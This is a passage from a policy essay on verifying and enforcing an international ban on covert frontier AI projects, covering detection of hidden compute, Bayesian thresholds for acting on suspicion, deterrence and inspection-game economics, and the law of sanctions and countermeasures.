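$$\frac{10^{24}}{5 \times 10^{5} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 5{,}050\ \text{seconds},$$

or 84 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of chips, with power at about 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s.

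| H100s | Power | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 84 minutes | 5.8 days |

A run to $10^{24}$ uses about 900 megawatt-hours in every row, because the larger sites draw more power for a shorter time. No outsider will notice an 84-minute run while it is happening, but there is a much better chance of noticing the preparations. Somebody has to buy the chips, put up or convert a building and connect it to a power supply, which takes months or years, and the building remains afterwards.

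Those preparations would be conspicuous for a project drawing 650 megawatts, more than twice the roughly 300 megawatts needed by xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025. Satellites could photograph the construction work, the substation and the rows of cooling equipment. Thermal images would show the site's heat day and night, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. A large commercial data centre has the same outline and gives off the same heat, so the images could establish only that a big computing site exists, and perhaps that it is missing from the register.

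A covert project drawing 13 megawatts would probably not attract attention, because a foundry, a refrigerated warehouse or an ordinary data centre could use about as much. Grid records help a little, since a computer hall that runs constantly has a different pattern of use from a factory that closes at weekends, but a bitcoin mine also runs constantly. The suspected government may also own the utility that holds the records, in which case analysts would have to estimate the load from power lines and heat.

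Spreading chips across many sites makes each site's power draw smaller and harder to detect. The reported plans for the Chinese desert involve 115,000 chips, which would draw about 150 megawatts at the same power per chip. Divided equally among three dozen data centres, that is roughly 4 megawatts each.

### Suppliers, insiders and spies

Companies that sell electrical transformers, cooling systems and servers know how much a customer ordered and where it was delivered, and they sometimes send staff to the site. According to Epoch AI, a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA, yet Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled. Suppliers' records and bank payments can show that somebody has built a large data center. But a bank or a weather service might buy the same equipment, and suppliers rarely need to ask what the computers are for.

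Insiders do know what they are for. Whistleblower programmes are also relatively simple and could start now, but Baker and colleagues say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Some arithmetic shows why numbers matter. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

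$$1 - 0.99^{n}.$$

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is under 10 per cent for 10 people, about 40 per cent for 50, and over 99 per cent for 500. But a government would choose its staff for their loyalty and might threaten their families, so the true chance per person could be far below 1 per cent. The chances also aren't independent, because seeing what happened to the first person who talked may deter everyone else.

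Large programmes also attract false reports. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If a programme covered all of them, and one in 10,000 made a false accusation each year, out of spite or because they had misunderstood a colleague's work, investigators would receive about seven false reports a year and might receive no true ones for a decade.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. But an engineer on a lawful military project has good reason to be evasive, and would probably look as nervous as one hiding a forbidden project. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them.

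Spies can get closest to proof. A stolen training log or an intercepted conversation between managers might reveal the size of a run, its purpose and who approved it. But ministries write plans for projects they never fund, and researchers exaggerate in private messages. Other governments have few ways to check such material, and Baker and colleagues list this difficulty among the main drawbacks of national intelligence.

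### Training spread over many sites

Until recently, training a large model required thousands of chips in one building with very fast connections between them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that small scattered sites would give no detectable heat or power signal, and that inspectors who found one might be unable to prove it belonged to a larger operation.

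Splitting a covert project across small sites weakens the evidence from satellites and power records most. It also makes a violation harder to prove. An undeclared hall with 10,000 chips violates the draft treaty regardless of who uses it or why. A site below the registration threshold is not a violation by itself, so the accuser would have to prove that it was working with other sites.

MIRI still thinks that such an operation would probably fail. Parties to its agreement would first track down most existing chips, leaving few for anyone to scatter. A very large run would require tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report the project. Inspectors who searched one site might find evidence linking it to the others. MIRI has also revised its definition of the clusters that states must register, so that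 it counts memory as well as speed. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

The argument about technicians is convincing for the largest runs but much less so for a run just above the treaty's limit, which would need far fewer sites and could get by with a small, carefully chosen staff. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem in 2024, writing that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. That would mean many more inspections, mostly of universities and ordinary companies.

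### Research on a few machines

A ban on research is even harder to verify. In a study that Scher cites, about two-thirds of recent AI innovations came from work that used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds took less than $10^{22}$ FLOP of experiments. MIRI's limits on chips and training runs would therefore not cover most of this work. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 17 American homes.

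Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. To detect forbidden research at that stage, MIRI's agreement would require anyone training a model with more than $10^{22}$ FLOP to show the code to inspectors, who would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unapproved method would be evidence of forbidden research, but it might also come from a company that had found a harmless way to improve its weather forecasts and used it without checking the list. The check also applies only to chips that inspectors know about, so a project with hidden chips could run the test on those.

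Scher admits that MIRI has no good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. Roughly, the category covers research that would make AI systems more capable, reduce the computing they need for the same work, or undermine verification. Companies routinely look for ways to reduce computing simply to cut the electricity bills for their chatbots.

The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher suspects that a few hundred of them are critical to progress. His gut estimate is that without the best 500, progress on algorithms would slow to about a third of its present rate. Governments could keep track of that many people. They could also place permanent auditors in companies that used to do the research, as American regulators do with the two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

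Experts who vanish from public life can reveal a secret project even without inspectors. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. But under a ban on AI research, thousands of researchers would stop publishing because the law required it, and many would change fields or retire. A few dozen who had gone to work in secret would be hard to pick out from the rest.

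Scher nonetheless thinks that governments could verify a research ban if they cared enough, because leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept very intrusive measures. They might, but inspectors with access to every laboratory would still need a way to tell which experiments were dangerous. Even a government that feared superintelligence might be reluctant to let a rival follow its best scientists around.

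### When AI systems do the research

Watching a few hundred people works only while people, rather than AI systems, do the most important research. When Scher made that argument, he thought AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and he expected verification to become harder once they were. His assumption about AI capabilities looks less safe now. A project that uses AI for most of its research has fewer employees who might talk, defect or disappear from conferences.

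However, automation would make such a project more dependent on chips, because automated researchers need computers to run on as well as for their experiments. A team of ten that uses 16 chips is nearly invisible, but to add the equivalent of a thousand researchers it may need a data centre, and then chip records and power use become useful evidence again. The number of chips it would need depends on how efficient the AI systems are, which is changing too quickly for anyone to put a reliable number in a treaty.

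The AI Futures Project's scenario starts the deal a year before AI systems can fully take over the coding side of AI research. One of the project's members writes that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began well after that point, and that an earlier start would be better still. A hidden project that already had an AI system good at AI research when the deal began could keep improving it. The scenario's planners also want authorised projects to advance mainly by adding chips and to limit improvements in algorithms, because new algorithms can leak to a covert project, while authorised chips stay where inspectors can see them.

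AI may also help the inspectors. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists because they have reliable lie detectors and tools that audit AI systems without exposing private data. The scenario's planners think somebody would very likely have found a project with 500,000 chips even without these inventions, though they are less sure of that.

Ordinary progress would keep reducing the amount of hardware a violator needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, agreements between states that don't trust each other would become impossible, because any of them could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

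## How sure a state should be before it acts

A government that suspects a covert AI project has to combine a few ambiguous reports into a probability, then decide whether that probability justifies the response it has in mind. The calculation is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses. The probabilities, losses and gains below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### From three reports to one probability

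In the invented case, analysts have 10,000 missing chips, an unexplained load of 14 megawatts and an engineer's story. Suppose that beforehand they put the chance of a covert project at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report would be if the project existed than if it did not. Let the ratio be 8 for the missing chips, 4 for the power load and 10 for the engineer. The odds become

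$$\frac{1}{19}\times 8\times 4\times 10 \approx 16.8,$$

which is a probability of about 94 per cent. The engineer's story alone would have brought the analysts only to 34 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the reports are independent. Suppose the analysts knew how many chips were missing and searched a hundred industrial parks until they found one with a spare 14 megawatts. They might well have found such a park in an honest country too, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. If the power load has a ratio of only 1.5, the final figure is about 86 per cent.

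| Evidence so far (illustrative) | Independent reports | Power load partly repeats the chip gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 5% |
| Missing chips | 30% | 30% |
| Power load | 63% | 39% |
| Engineer | 94% | 86% |

American intelligence analysts would describe probabilities of both 94 and 86 per cent as "very likely". A minister who wanted to act only above 90 per cent could not tell from that phrase whether to go ahead.

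The ratios are also debatable. A ratio of 8 for the missing chips assumes that honest countries seldom lose track of so many. But *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that only 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Even if investigators traced much of the remainder, about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. With records that poor, a gap of 10,000 is not very surprising, and a ratio of 2 might be fairer. If the other two ratios stayed the same, that would reduce 94 per cent to 81.

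### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the accused state is guilty. Acting against a guilty state brings a benefit $B$ compared with doing nothing, and acting against an innocent one brings a cost $C$. Acting is better on average if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The threshold is 20 per cent if the ratio of $C$ to $B$ is 1:4, and 80 per cent if it is 4:1. In the invented case, a government with a 20 per cent threshold would act on the missing chips alone, while one with an 80 per cent threshold would wait for the engineer.

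Harsher responses have higher thresholds. For an inspection, a government might set its ratio at 1:9 and request it at a probability of 10 per cent. For a missile strike, it might set the ratio at 9:1 and require a probability of 90 per cent.

The formula compares acting with never acting, but a government can often wait for better evidence. Suppose $B$ is 40, $C$ is 10 and analysts are 63 per cent sure that a state has a covert project. Acting now is worth $0.63\times40-0.37\times10$, or 21.5. Suppose also that an inspection next month would settle the matter, with no drawback except the delay. Waiting for it avoids the risk of punishing an innocent state, but a covert project might by then be too advanced to stop. Waiting is better if the chance of that happening is below about 15 per cent. If the analysts were 86 per cent sure, the chance would have to be below about 4 per cent. So waiting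 may be better even when the probability is above the threshold for acting, and much of the argument about waiting for proof is about how fast a covert project could finish.

*Efficient Awards and Standards of Proof in Judicial Proceedings* (Rubinfeld and Sappington, 1987) considers how a court can minimise the combined losses from convicting the innocent, acquitting the guilty and making defendants spend money on their defence. The formula omits the last of these. An innocent state would have to reveal secrets as well as spend money to defend itself, so a rule that rarely punishes innocent states could still harm them.

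### Fear of extinction and fear of war

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists loss of control over powerful AI and war between great powers among the routes to catastrophe. People who worry mostly about loss of control tend to put a large $B$ into the formula, while those who worry mostly about war put in a large $C$. They can therefore agree that a covert project is 63 per cent likely and still disagree about what to do.

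War affects $B$ as well as $C$, because a guilty state can retaliate too. Let $H$ be the expected harm that a strike would prevent if the project is real, $W$ the expected cost of a war that the strike might start, and $I$ the other harm done to an innocent target. If the risk of war is the same in both cases, then $B = H - W$ and $C = W + I$, so the threshold is

$$\frac{W+I}{H+I}.$$

With $H$ at 100, $W$ at 20 and $I$ at 5, the threshold is 24 per cent. Someone who thinks the project could kill everyone might raise $H$ to 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 per cent. Someone who keeps $H$ at 100 but puts the expected harm from war at 90 gets a threshold of 90 per cent. If $W$ is larger than $H$, the threshold is above 100 per cent, and even proof would not justify a strike. Better evidence would therefore not change the minds of some opponents of force.

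The figure of 2.5 per cent is troubling because it is below the 5 per cent prior, so it would justify bombing a country about which analysts had no reports. $H$ may be wrong, since it has to allow for the chance that the project would fail anyway or that an attack would merely delay it. $W$ may also be wrong, since a war between nuclear powers could kill a very large number of people. Even if such a war is unlikely, $W$ has to include those deaths multiplied by their probability, because the calculation treats the potential catastrophe from the project in the same way.

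Technical experts cannot settle these numbers. Daley makes this point about the failed 1963 talks on test-ban inspections, where each government's number reflected how much remaining doubt it would accept and did not come from seismologists.

### When a lower standard deters less

The threshold formula takes the suspected project as given. A government also wants to discourage future projects, and penalties on suspicion can weaken the incentive to comply, as the example in the section on proof showed. To find out when this happens, let $g$ be the gain from cheating, $S$ the penalty, $p_G$ the chance of punishment for a guilty state and $p_I$ the chance for an innocent one. A cheat can expect $g - p_G S$, while a state that complies can expect $-p_I S$. It complies only if

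$$(p_G - p_I)\,S \ge g.$$

The table applies this to a gain of 30 and a penalty of 100.

| Standard of proof (illustrative) | Punished if guilty | Punished if innocent | Extra expected penalty for cheating | Deters a gain of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 30% | 1% | 29 | No |
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 55 | Yes |
| Loose | 75% | 50% | 25 | No |

The loose standard catches the most cheats and deters the least. The very strict standard narrowly fails too, because too many cheats escape.

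Economists have analysed this question for courts. Ivan Png's 1986 article on damages and judicial error is an early study of how both kinds of mistake weaken incentives, but it does not analyse how strict the standard of proof should be. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* begins with a model in which people choose between a harmful act and a harmless one. In that model, the best standard maximises the gap between $p_G$ and $p_I$, the probabilities of convicting a guilty and an innocent person. A court should therefore relax its standard until convicting one more of every hundred guilty people would also mean convicting one more of every hundred innocent people.

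In this model, the best standard doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Missed breaches and false accusations both affect the same decision, whether to cheat, so only their rates matter. (Kaplow assumes that enforcement is too weak to deter every harmful act, which seems safe here.) The danger of extinction therefore doesn't justify a looser standard on the grounds that deterrence matters more. It can justify one for stopping a project already under way, but other states have less reason to comply if they see a government acting on weak evidence.

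Kaplow's fuller model gives the size of the harm a role again. Mistaken penalties also discourage useful activities that look like violations, an effect that economists call chilling. Kaplow's examples include doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued. With AI, a weather service might abandon a lawful data centre because foreign analysts could mistake it for a covert one. The best standard now satisfies

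$$f_H(b_H)\,(h-b_H) = \gamma\,p_B'\,f_B(b_B)\,b_B.$$

The left side is the benefit of deterring a little more cheating. It is the density of would-be cheats who are undecided between cheating and complying, $f_H(b_H)$, times $h - b_H$, the harm each would do minus its private gain. The right side is the loss from chilling lawful projects. $f_B(b_B)$ is the density of lawful projects that their owners are on the verge of abandoning, and $b_B$ is what each is worth. $\gamma$ measures how common opportunities for lawful projects are compared with opportunities to cheat, and $p_B'$ is how fast mistaken penalties rise as correct ones do.

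For covert AI development, a catastrophic $h$ favours a looser standard, but $\gamma$ is also very large, because ordinary data centres vastly outnumber secret ones, and this favours a stricter standard. A government can't use the model to work out which effect is bigger. But since both matter in the model, arguments that mention only the size of the danger, or only the number of innocent projects, are incomplete.

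Kaplow also criticises work that treats the harm from a false positive or a false negative as fixed, as the formula $C/(B+C)$ does. That harm depends on how people respond to the standard, because their responses change how many guilty and innocent parties come under suspicion. People who care about wrongful accusations for their own sake have a further reason to set a strict standard. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard suits a system meant mainly to create good incentives, and that civil law's higher standard suits one that gives more weight to avoiding mistakes.

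A government can sometimes strengthen deterrence without accepting weaker evidence. In the table, raising the penalty from 100 to 110 would make the very strict standard deter, since 29 per cent of 110 is 31.9. Kaplow finds that a heavier sanction can allow a tougher burden of proof, and that more enforcement effort can replace a looser burden. More inspectors cost money, but they discourage fewer lawful projects than penalties based on weak evidence would. A heavier penalty deters only if states believe somebody will impose it.

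False alarms also add up across countries. A 5 per cent yearly rate may sound tolerable for a single state, but over 20 innocent states the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%,$$

assuming that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that one of the 20 is cheating and the system catches it 60 per cent of the time. The average year then brings 0.6 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so any given alarm is more likely to be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would reduce the chance of an error among 20 innocent states to 18 per cent.

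### A treaty that works can undermine its own enforcement

A rule that punishes states only above a fixed probability of cheating can undermine a successful treaty. If the treaty deters nearly everyone, the prior probability of cheating should fall, which makes the same evidence less convincing. With a prior of 0.5 per cent, the three overlapping reports that gave 86 per cent would give only 38. A council with an 80 per cent threshold would then let the project continue, despite having the same evidence about the chips, the power load and the engineer. Other states might notice and start cheating.

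*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) avoids this by setting a minimum strength of evidence instead of a minimum probability of guilt. It argues more generally that the best requirement depends on factors almost entirely different from those behind rules such as "more likely than not". A treaty could set such a minimum by specifying in advance that a chip gap above a certain size, together with an unanswered query, triggers a penalty. An accused state would know what evidence counted against it, but a careful violator would also know what size of gap to stay below.

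Inspection games, which mathematicians began to study for arms control in the early 1960s, have a similar problem. In the simplest version, a state decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to visit. If the gain is still 30 and the penalty 100, and a visit always exposes a breach, the state gains on average from cheating when the chance of a visit is below 30 per cent. If the inspector loses 1 by visiting and 50 from an undetected breach, it has a reason to visit only when the chance of cheating is above 2 per cent.

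If the state never cheated, the inspector would stop visiting to save money, and the state could then cheat safely. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, with the inspector visiting 30 per cent of the time and the state cheating 2 per cent of the time. Tripling the penalty to 300 leaves cheating at 2 per cent, because the inspector responds by cutting its visits to 10 per cent. Halving the cost of a visit reduces cheating to 1 per cent.

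An inspector can do better by publicly committing to visit slightly more than 30 per cent of the time. If the state believes the commitment, its best choice is to comply. This favours an agency with a guaranteed budget and a fixed schedule over a national government that decides each time whether to visit, because the government will be tempted to stop when nothing seems wrong.

Inspectors who visit only a sample of sites can still create a substantial risk for a large violator. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to check satellites for nuclear warheads, gives a formula for small samples. If inspectors check a fraction $f$ of the satellites and recognise a warhead with probability $\kappa$, the chance of discovering at least one of $D$ warheads is about

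$$1-(1-\kappa f)^D.$$

If inspectors sampled 10 per cent of declared data centres and recognised 80 per cent of the forbidden runs at the sites they sampled, a violator with one forbidden run would have an 8 per cent chance of being discovered. Five runs at different sites would raise that chance to 34 per cent, enough to deter in the example above. However, the formula assumes no false positives, and inspectors can sample only from a list of known sites.

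Routine checks and responses to suspicion also need separate rules. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow finds important differences between auditing acts at random, posting officials to watch for violations, and investigating after a harmful act is discovered. Investigating after the harm is poorly suited to covert AI development, because other states want to intervene before any harm is visible.

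### War without conclusive evidence

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, apply similar reasoning to preventive war. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters it and peace follows. If a state might be able to hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

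A simple version of the problem resembles an inspection game in which states can attack suspected cheaters. Suppose a covert project costs money to build, so a state that is sure of being attacked won't start one. Cheating is worthwhile if no state cheats, because rivals then have no reason to attack, but not if every state cheats, because rivals then attack every suspect. Between these extremes, a rival is willing to attack only some of the time, and it is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the chance of guilt equals its action threshold.

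If a state attacks when the probability of guilt is 20 per cent, and has no evidence to separate the guilty from the innocent, four out of five attacks would hit an innocent state. More effective weapons increase the benefit of hitting a real project, which lowers the threshold for attacking, so a smaller share of the states attacked are guilty. An innocent state therefore has a strong interest in openness, but it may be unable to prove that it has no covert project.

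*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason for less pessimism. It considers states that have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' past and present strength. It finds that fear of a stronger rival can still cause war, but less often than predicted by models that assume states can foresee power shifts. The two results concern different kinds of doubt. A government may attack to be safe if it is unsure whether a rival has a secret project, but it has less reason to attack if it is unsure whether that project would bring a decisive advantage. Leaders would be in the most dangerous position if they were confident that superintelligence would bring dominance but could not see who was building it.

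### What the formulas leave out

The likelihood ratios assume that nobody fabricated the evidence, but in a dispute between rivals somebody may have. Suppose that an engineer would come forward with such a story 20 per cent of the time if the project existed and 2 per cent of the time if it did not, which would give a ratio of 10. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that a third country, hoping to provoke a quarrel, sends a false defector whether or not the project exists, the ratio falls to about 4.5. The 86 per cent estimate then falls to 74 per cent, below an 80 per cent threshold. The guilty state can also deceive, either by supplying convincing innocent explanations or by feeding a rival false reports that it can later expose, so that nobody believes the true ones.

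Analysts can also mislead themselves, particularly if they know what their ministers want to hear. If each of the three ratios is 1.5 times as large as it should be, the combined evidence looks more than three times as strong as it is. A probability that should be 65 per cent then becomes 86 per cent, though no single exaggeration would seem outrageous to a reviewer. The American misjudgement of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is the obvious warning.

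Opponents of action, or of any agreement, can exaggerate doubt in the same way. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made it look easiest and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley recommends testing such evasion methods against assumptions that both governments have agreed on beforehand, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Such testing would be harder to arrange for a defector's testimony than for a sensor.

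The prior may be the least reliable number, because no country has yet broken an AI treaty and so there is no record for estimating how often countries do. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior.

| Prior (illustrative) | After three independent reports | After three partly overlapping reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24% | 11% |
| 1% | 76% | 55% |
| 5% | 94% | 86% |
| 20% | 99% | 97% |

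Before seeing any reports, a government friendly to the suspected state might reasonably put the chance of a covert AI programme at 1 per cent, and a hostile one might put it at 20. Given the same overlapping reports, their estimates would rise to 55 and 97 per cent, and each could accuse the other of ignoring the evidence.

Better research would narrow the range somewhat. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain, though it thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal. But the probabilities may change while researchers study them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies for hiding nuclear programmes and technologies for finding them. They expect AI to improve concealment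 quickly and smoothly, while detection improves in bursts, usually after a crisis. They conclude that analysts lack the data to assign probabilities with confidence, even in a field with decades of inspections.

An intelligence report can at least state its assumptions. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting forbidden uses of AI in academic writing, recommends stating the prior, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. In the invented case, analysts might write that a covert project is 86 per cent likely on a prior of 5 per cent and 55 per cent likely on a prior of 1 per cent. They might add that the evidence from the power load partly overlaps with the evidence from the chip gap, and that nobody has yet been inside the hall.

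## What sanctions on an assessed breach require

In 1961, when arms control negotiators were arguing mostly about instruments and inspectors, Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects other states to respond in a way that leaves it worse off. He doubted that other states would always do so. A government that responds spends money and loses votes, and a violator can encourage hesitation by disputing the evidence.

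A state accused of covert AI development could usually dispute the accusation. Suppose the accuser in the invented case, which judges a hidden data centre 86 per cent likely, asks other countries to stop selling chips to the accused state. They will want to know how much evidence this sanction requires and whether anyone besides the accuser has checked the evidence. The accused state will want to see the case against it, which the accuser can't fully show without exposing the engineer. If the suspected data centre turns out to be a bitcoin mine, somebody must have the power to lift the sanction and a reason to do so. If only one country stops selling, the accused state can buy chips elsewhere.

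Governments already impose sanctions on evidence that would not convict anyone of a crime, and their rules handle these problems with varying success.

### The evidence tests in use

The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, may add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts also require a police officer to have "specific and articulable facts" before briefly stopping someone in the street.

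BIS therefore doesn't have to conclude that a company has done anything wrong. On 23 November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with some 50,000 processors missing from NVIDIA's catalogue, and six other companies in South-East Asia. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* described the test accurately when complaining that such restrictions rely on presumed risks and not on proven violations.

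The European Union's test comes mostly from its judges. In 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. He sued and won in 2008 because nobody had told him the reasons, but the EU relisted him within months. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", as quoted by Carter-Ruck, Kadi's law firm. Judges have to check whether the alleged facts are true, and one well-supported reason can be enough to uphold a listing. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) recounts how the judges compared each reason for relisting Kadi with his reply. They found that the EU had produced no evidence to support the claim that he was involved in terrorism.

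This still does not require proof. The judges accepted that a listing may rely on suspicion, and of the allegations they considered detailed enough, one described only a possibility. But the authority has to show the facts that make the suspicion reasonable.

The EU has a separate sanctions law for cyberattacks. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) covers attempted attacks as well as successful ones, if the attempt could have had a significant effect. It requires the Council, where the member governments meet, to publish its grounds for each listing, but it sets no standard of proof, so the *Kadi II* test applies. The accompanying decision adds that sanctioning a hacker is not the same as blaming a government for the attack. A similar separation would help with a covert AI project. States could cut off the company that owns the hall if they had good evidence against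 it, without first agreeing on whether its government knew.

The main American order on cyber sanctions gives officials more discretion. The Treasury may freeze the property of anyone it "determines" to be responsible for certain malicious activities online. The activities must be reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to the country, or have materially contributed to one, but the order doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Judges can review a freeze, though they mostly defer to the Treasury and may consider classified evidence that the target never sees.

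The Security Council's expert panels investigate breaches of UN sanctions and report to the committees that impose them. In 2006 a Council working group recommended that panels rely on verified documents and, where possible, on what their own experts have seen. The experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used at least three independent sources to corroborate claims they couldn't observe themselves. The invented case would not meet the three-source rule if the power load and the chip gap are partly the same evidence, because they would not be independent.

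| System | Evidence test | Who decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts | A committee of US departments | The same committee |
| US cyber sanctions | A Treasury determination, with no stated standard of proof | The Treasury, after consulting two other departments | The Treasury, or US courts |
| EU listings, including cyber | A sufficiently solid factual basis | All the member governments | The Council, or EU courts |
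| UN al-Qaeda and Islamic State list | A detailed statement of the case, which a reviewer checks for a "reasonable and credible basis" | All 15 members of a Security Council committee | The committee, usually on the reviewer's advice |
| UN expert panels | Verified documents, direct observation or corroboration | The panel reports and a committee of states decides | The committee |

### Getting off a list

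The committee that decides which companies are on the Entity List consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. They can correct one another's mistakes, but they all work for the government making the accusation. According to BIS (2025), the committee adds a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. When all five departments take part, three are enough to add a company, and any one can block its removal.

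A listed company may ask in writing to be removed, but BIS sends the request to the same committee, whose decision is final within the agency. The company generally has to satisfy officials that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. A company that never did anything wrong faces the difficulty of proving a negative. In *Kadi II*, the European judges instead placed the burden on the authority, which must show that its reasons are well founded once a person challenges a listing.

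In October 2024 BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian software company, from the Entity List, saying the company had taken significant steps to improve its human rights controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A year later BIS removed a Chinese entity because additional information persuaded officials that the entity posed no significant risk. Sandvine's removal is the more useful precedent for deterrence because it rewarded a change in conduct, and a company that knows what will end a sanction has a reason to do it.

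American courts have little power to review Entity List decisions, but they review some other lists more closely. In June 2026 the Pentagon renewed its accusation that Alibaba supports the Chinese military. In late October a federal judge ruled in Alibaba's favour and blocked some of the resulting restrictions, according to Global Times, which cited Reuters.

The UN's al-Qaeda list has had an independent reviewer, the Ombudsperson, since 2010. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off after 60 days unless all the committee's members vote to keep it or the Security Council decides otherwise. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review, nine months before he won his final case in Europe. Other UN sanctions lists don't have an Ombudsperson.

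Even a good review procedure can't give back the time an innocent target loses. Kadi spent almost twelve years in litigation and under sanctions. A company wrongly cut off from chips for six months may lose its customers to a rival. Sanctions that expire unless their supporters renew them would reduce this harm. Entries on the Entity List have no expiry date, but EU governments renew most of their sanctions every six or twelve months, and any one government can end a measure by blocking its renewal.

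### When a mistaken state has to pay

A state may generally stop selling chips to another country for any reason, including a suspicion that proves wrong. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* (1986) that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other obligation requires it. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful step retorsion.

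Trade treaties complicate such sanctions. The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid most export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States says each country can judge for itself what its security requires. But in 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia ruled that WTO panels may review whether some of the exception's conditions are met. If the American position is right, governments can restrict chip exports on almost any evidence.

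A countermeasure is different because it would be unlawful without a prior breach by the other side. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is a common example, because those reserves normally have immunity. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state must first ask the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It may not use force, and the harm it does must be proportionate to the injury. It must choose reversible measures as far as possible, and it must stop when the other side complies.

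The breach must also be real. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may itself be responsible if the assessment is wrong. If the accuser in the invented case freezes the accused government's reserves and the hall turns out to contain a bitcoin mine, the accuser has broken the law and owes reparation. This holds even if its analysts were careful and honest and 86 per cent was the right figure on the evidence they had.

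A state can also lose in court when its accusation is correct. In 1989, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, which it had agreed to build in a treaty with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

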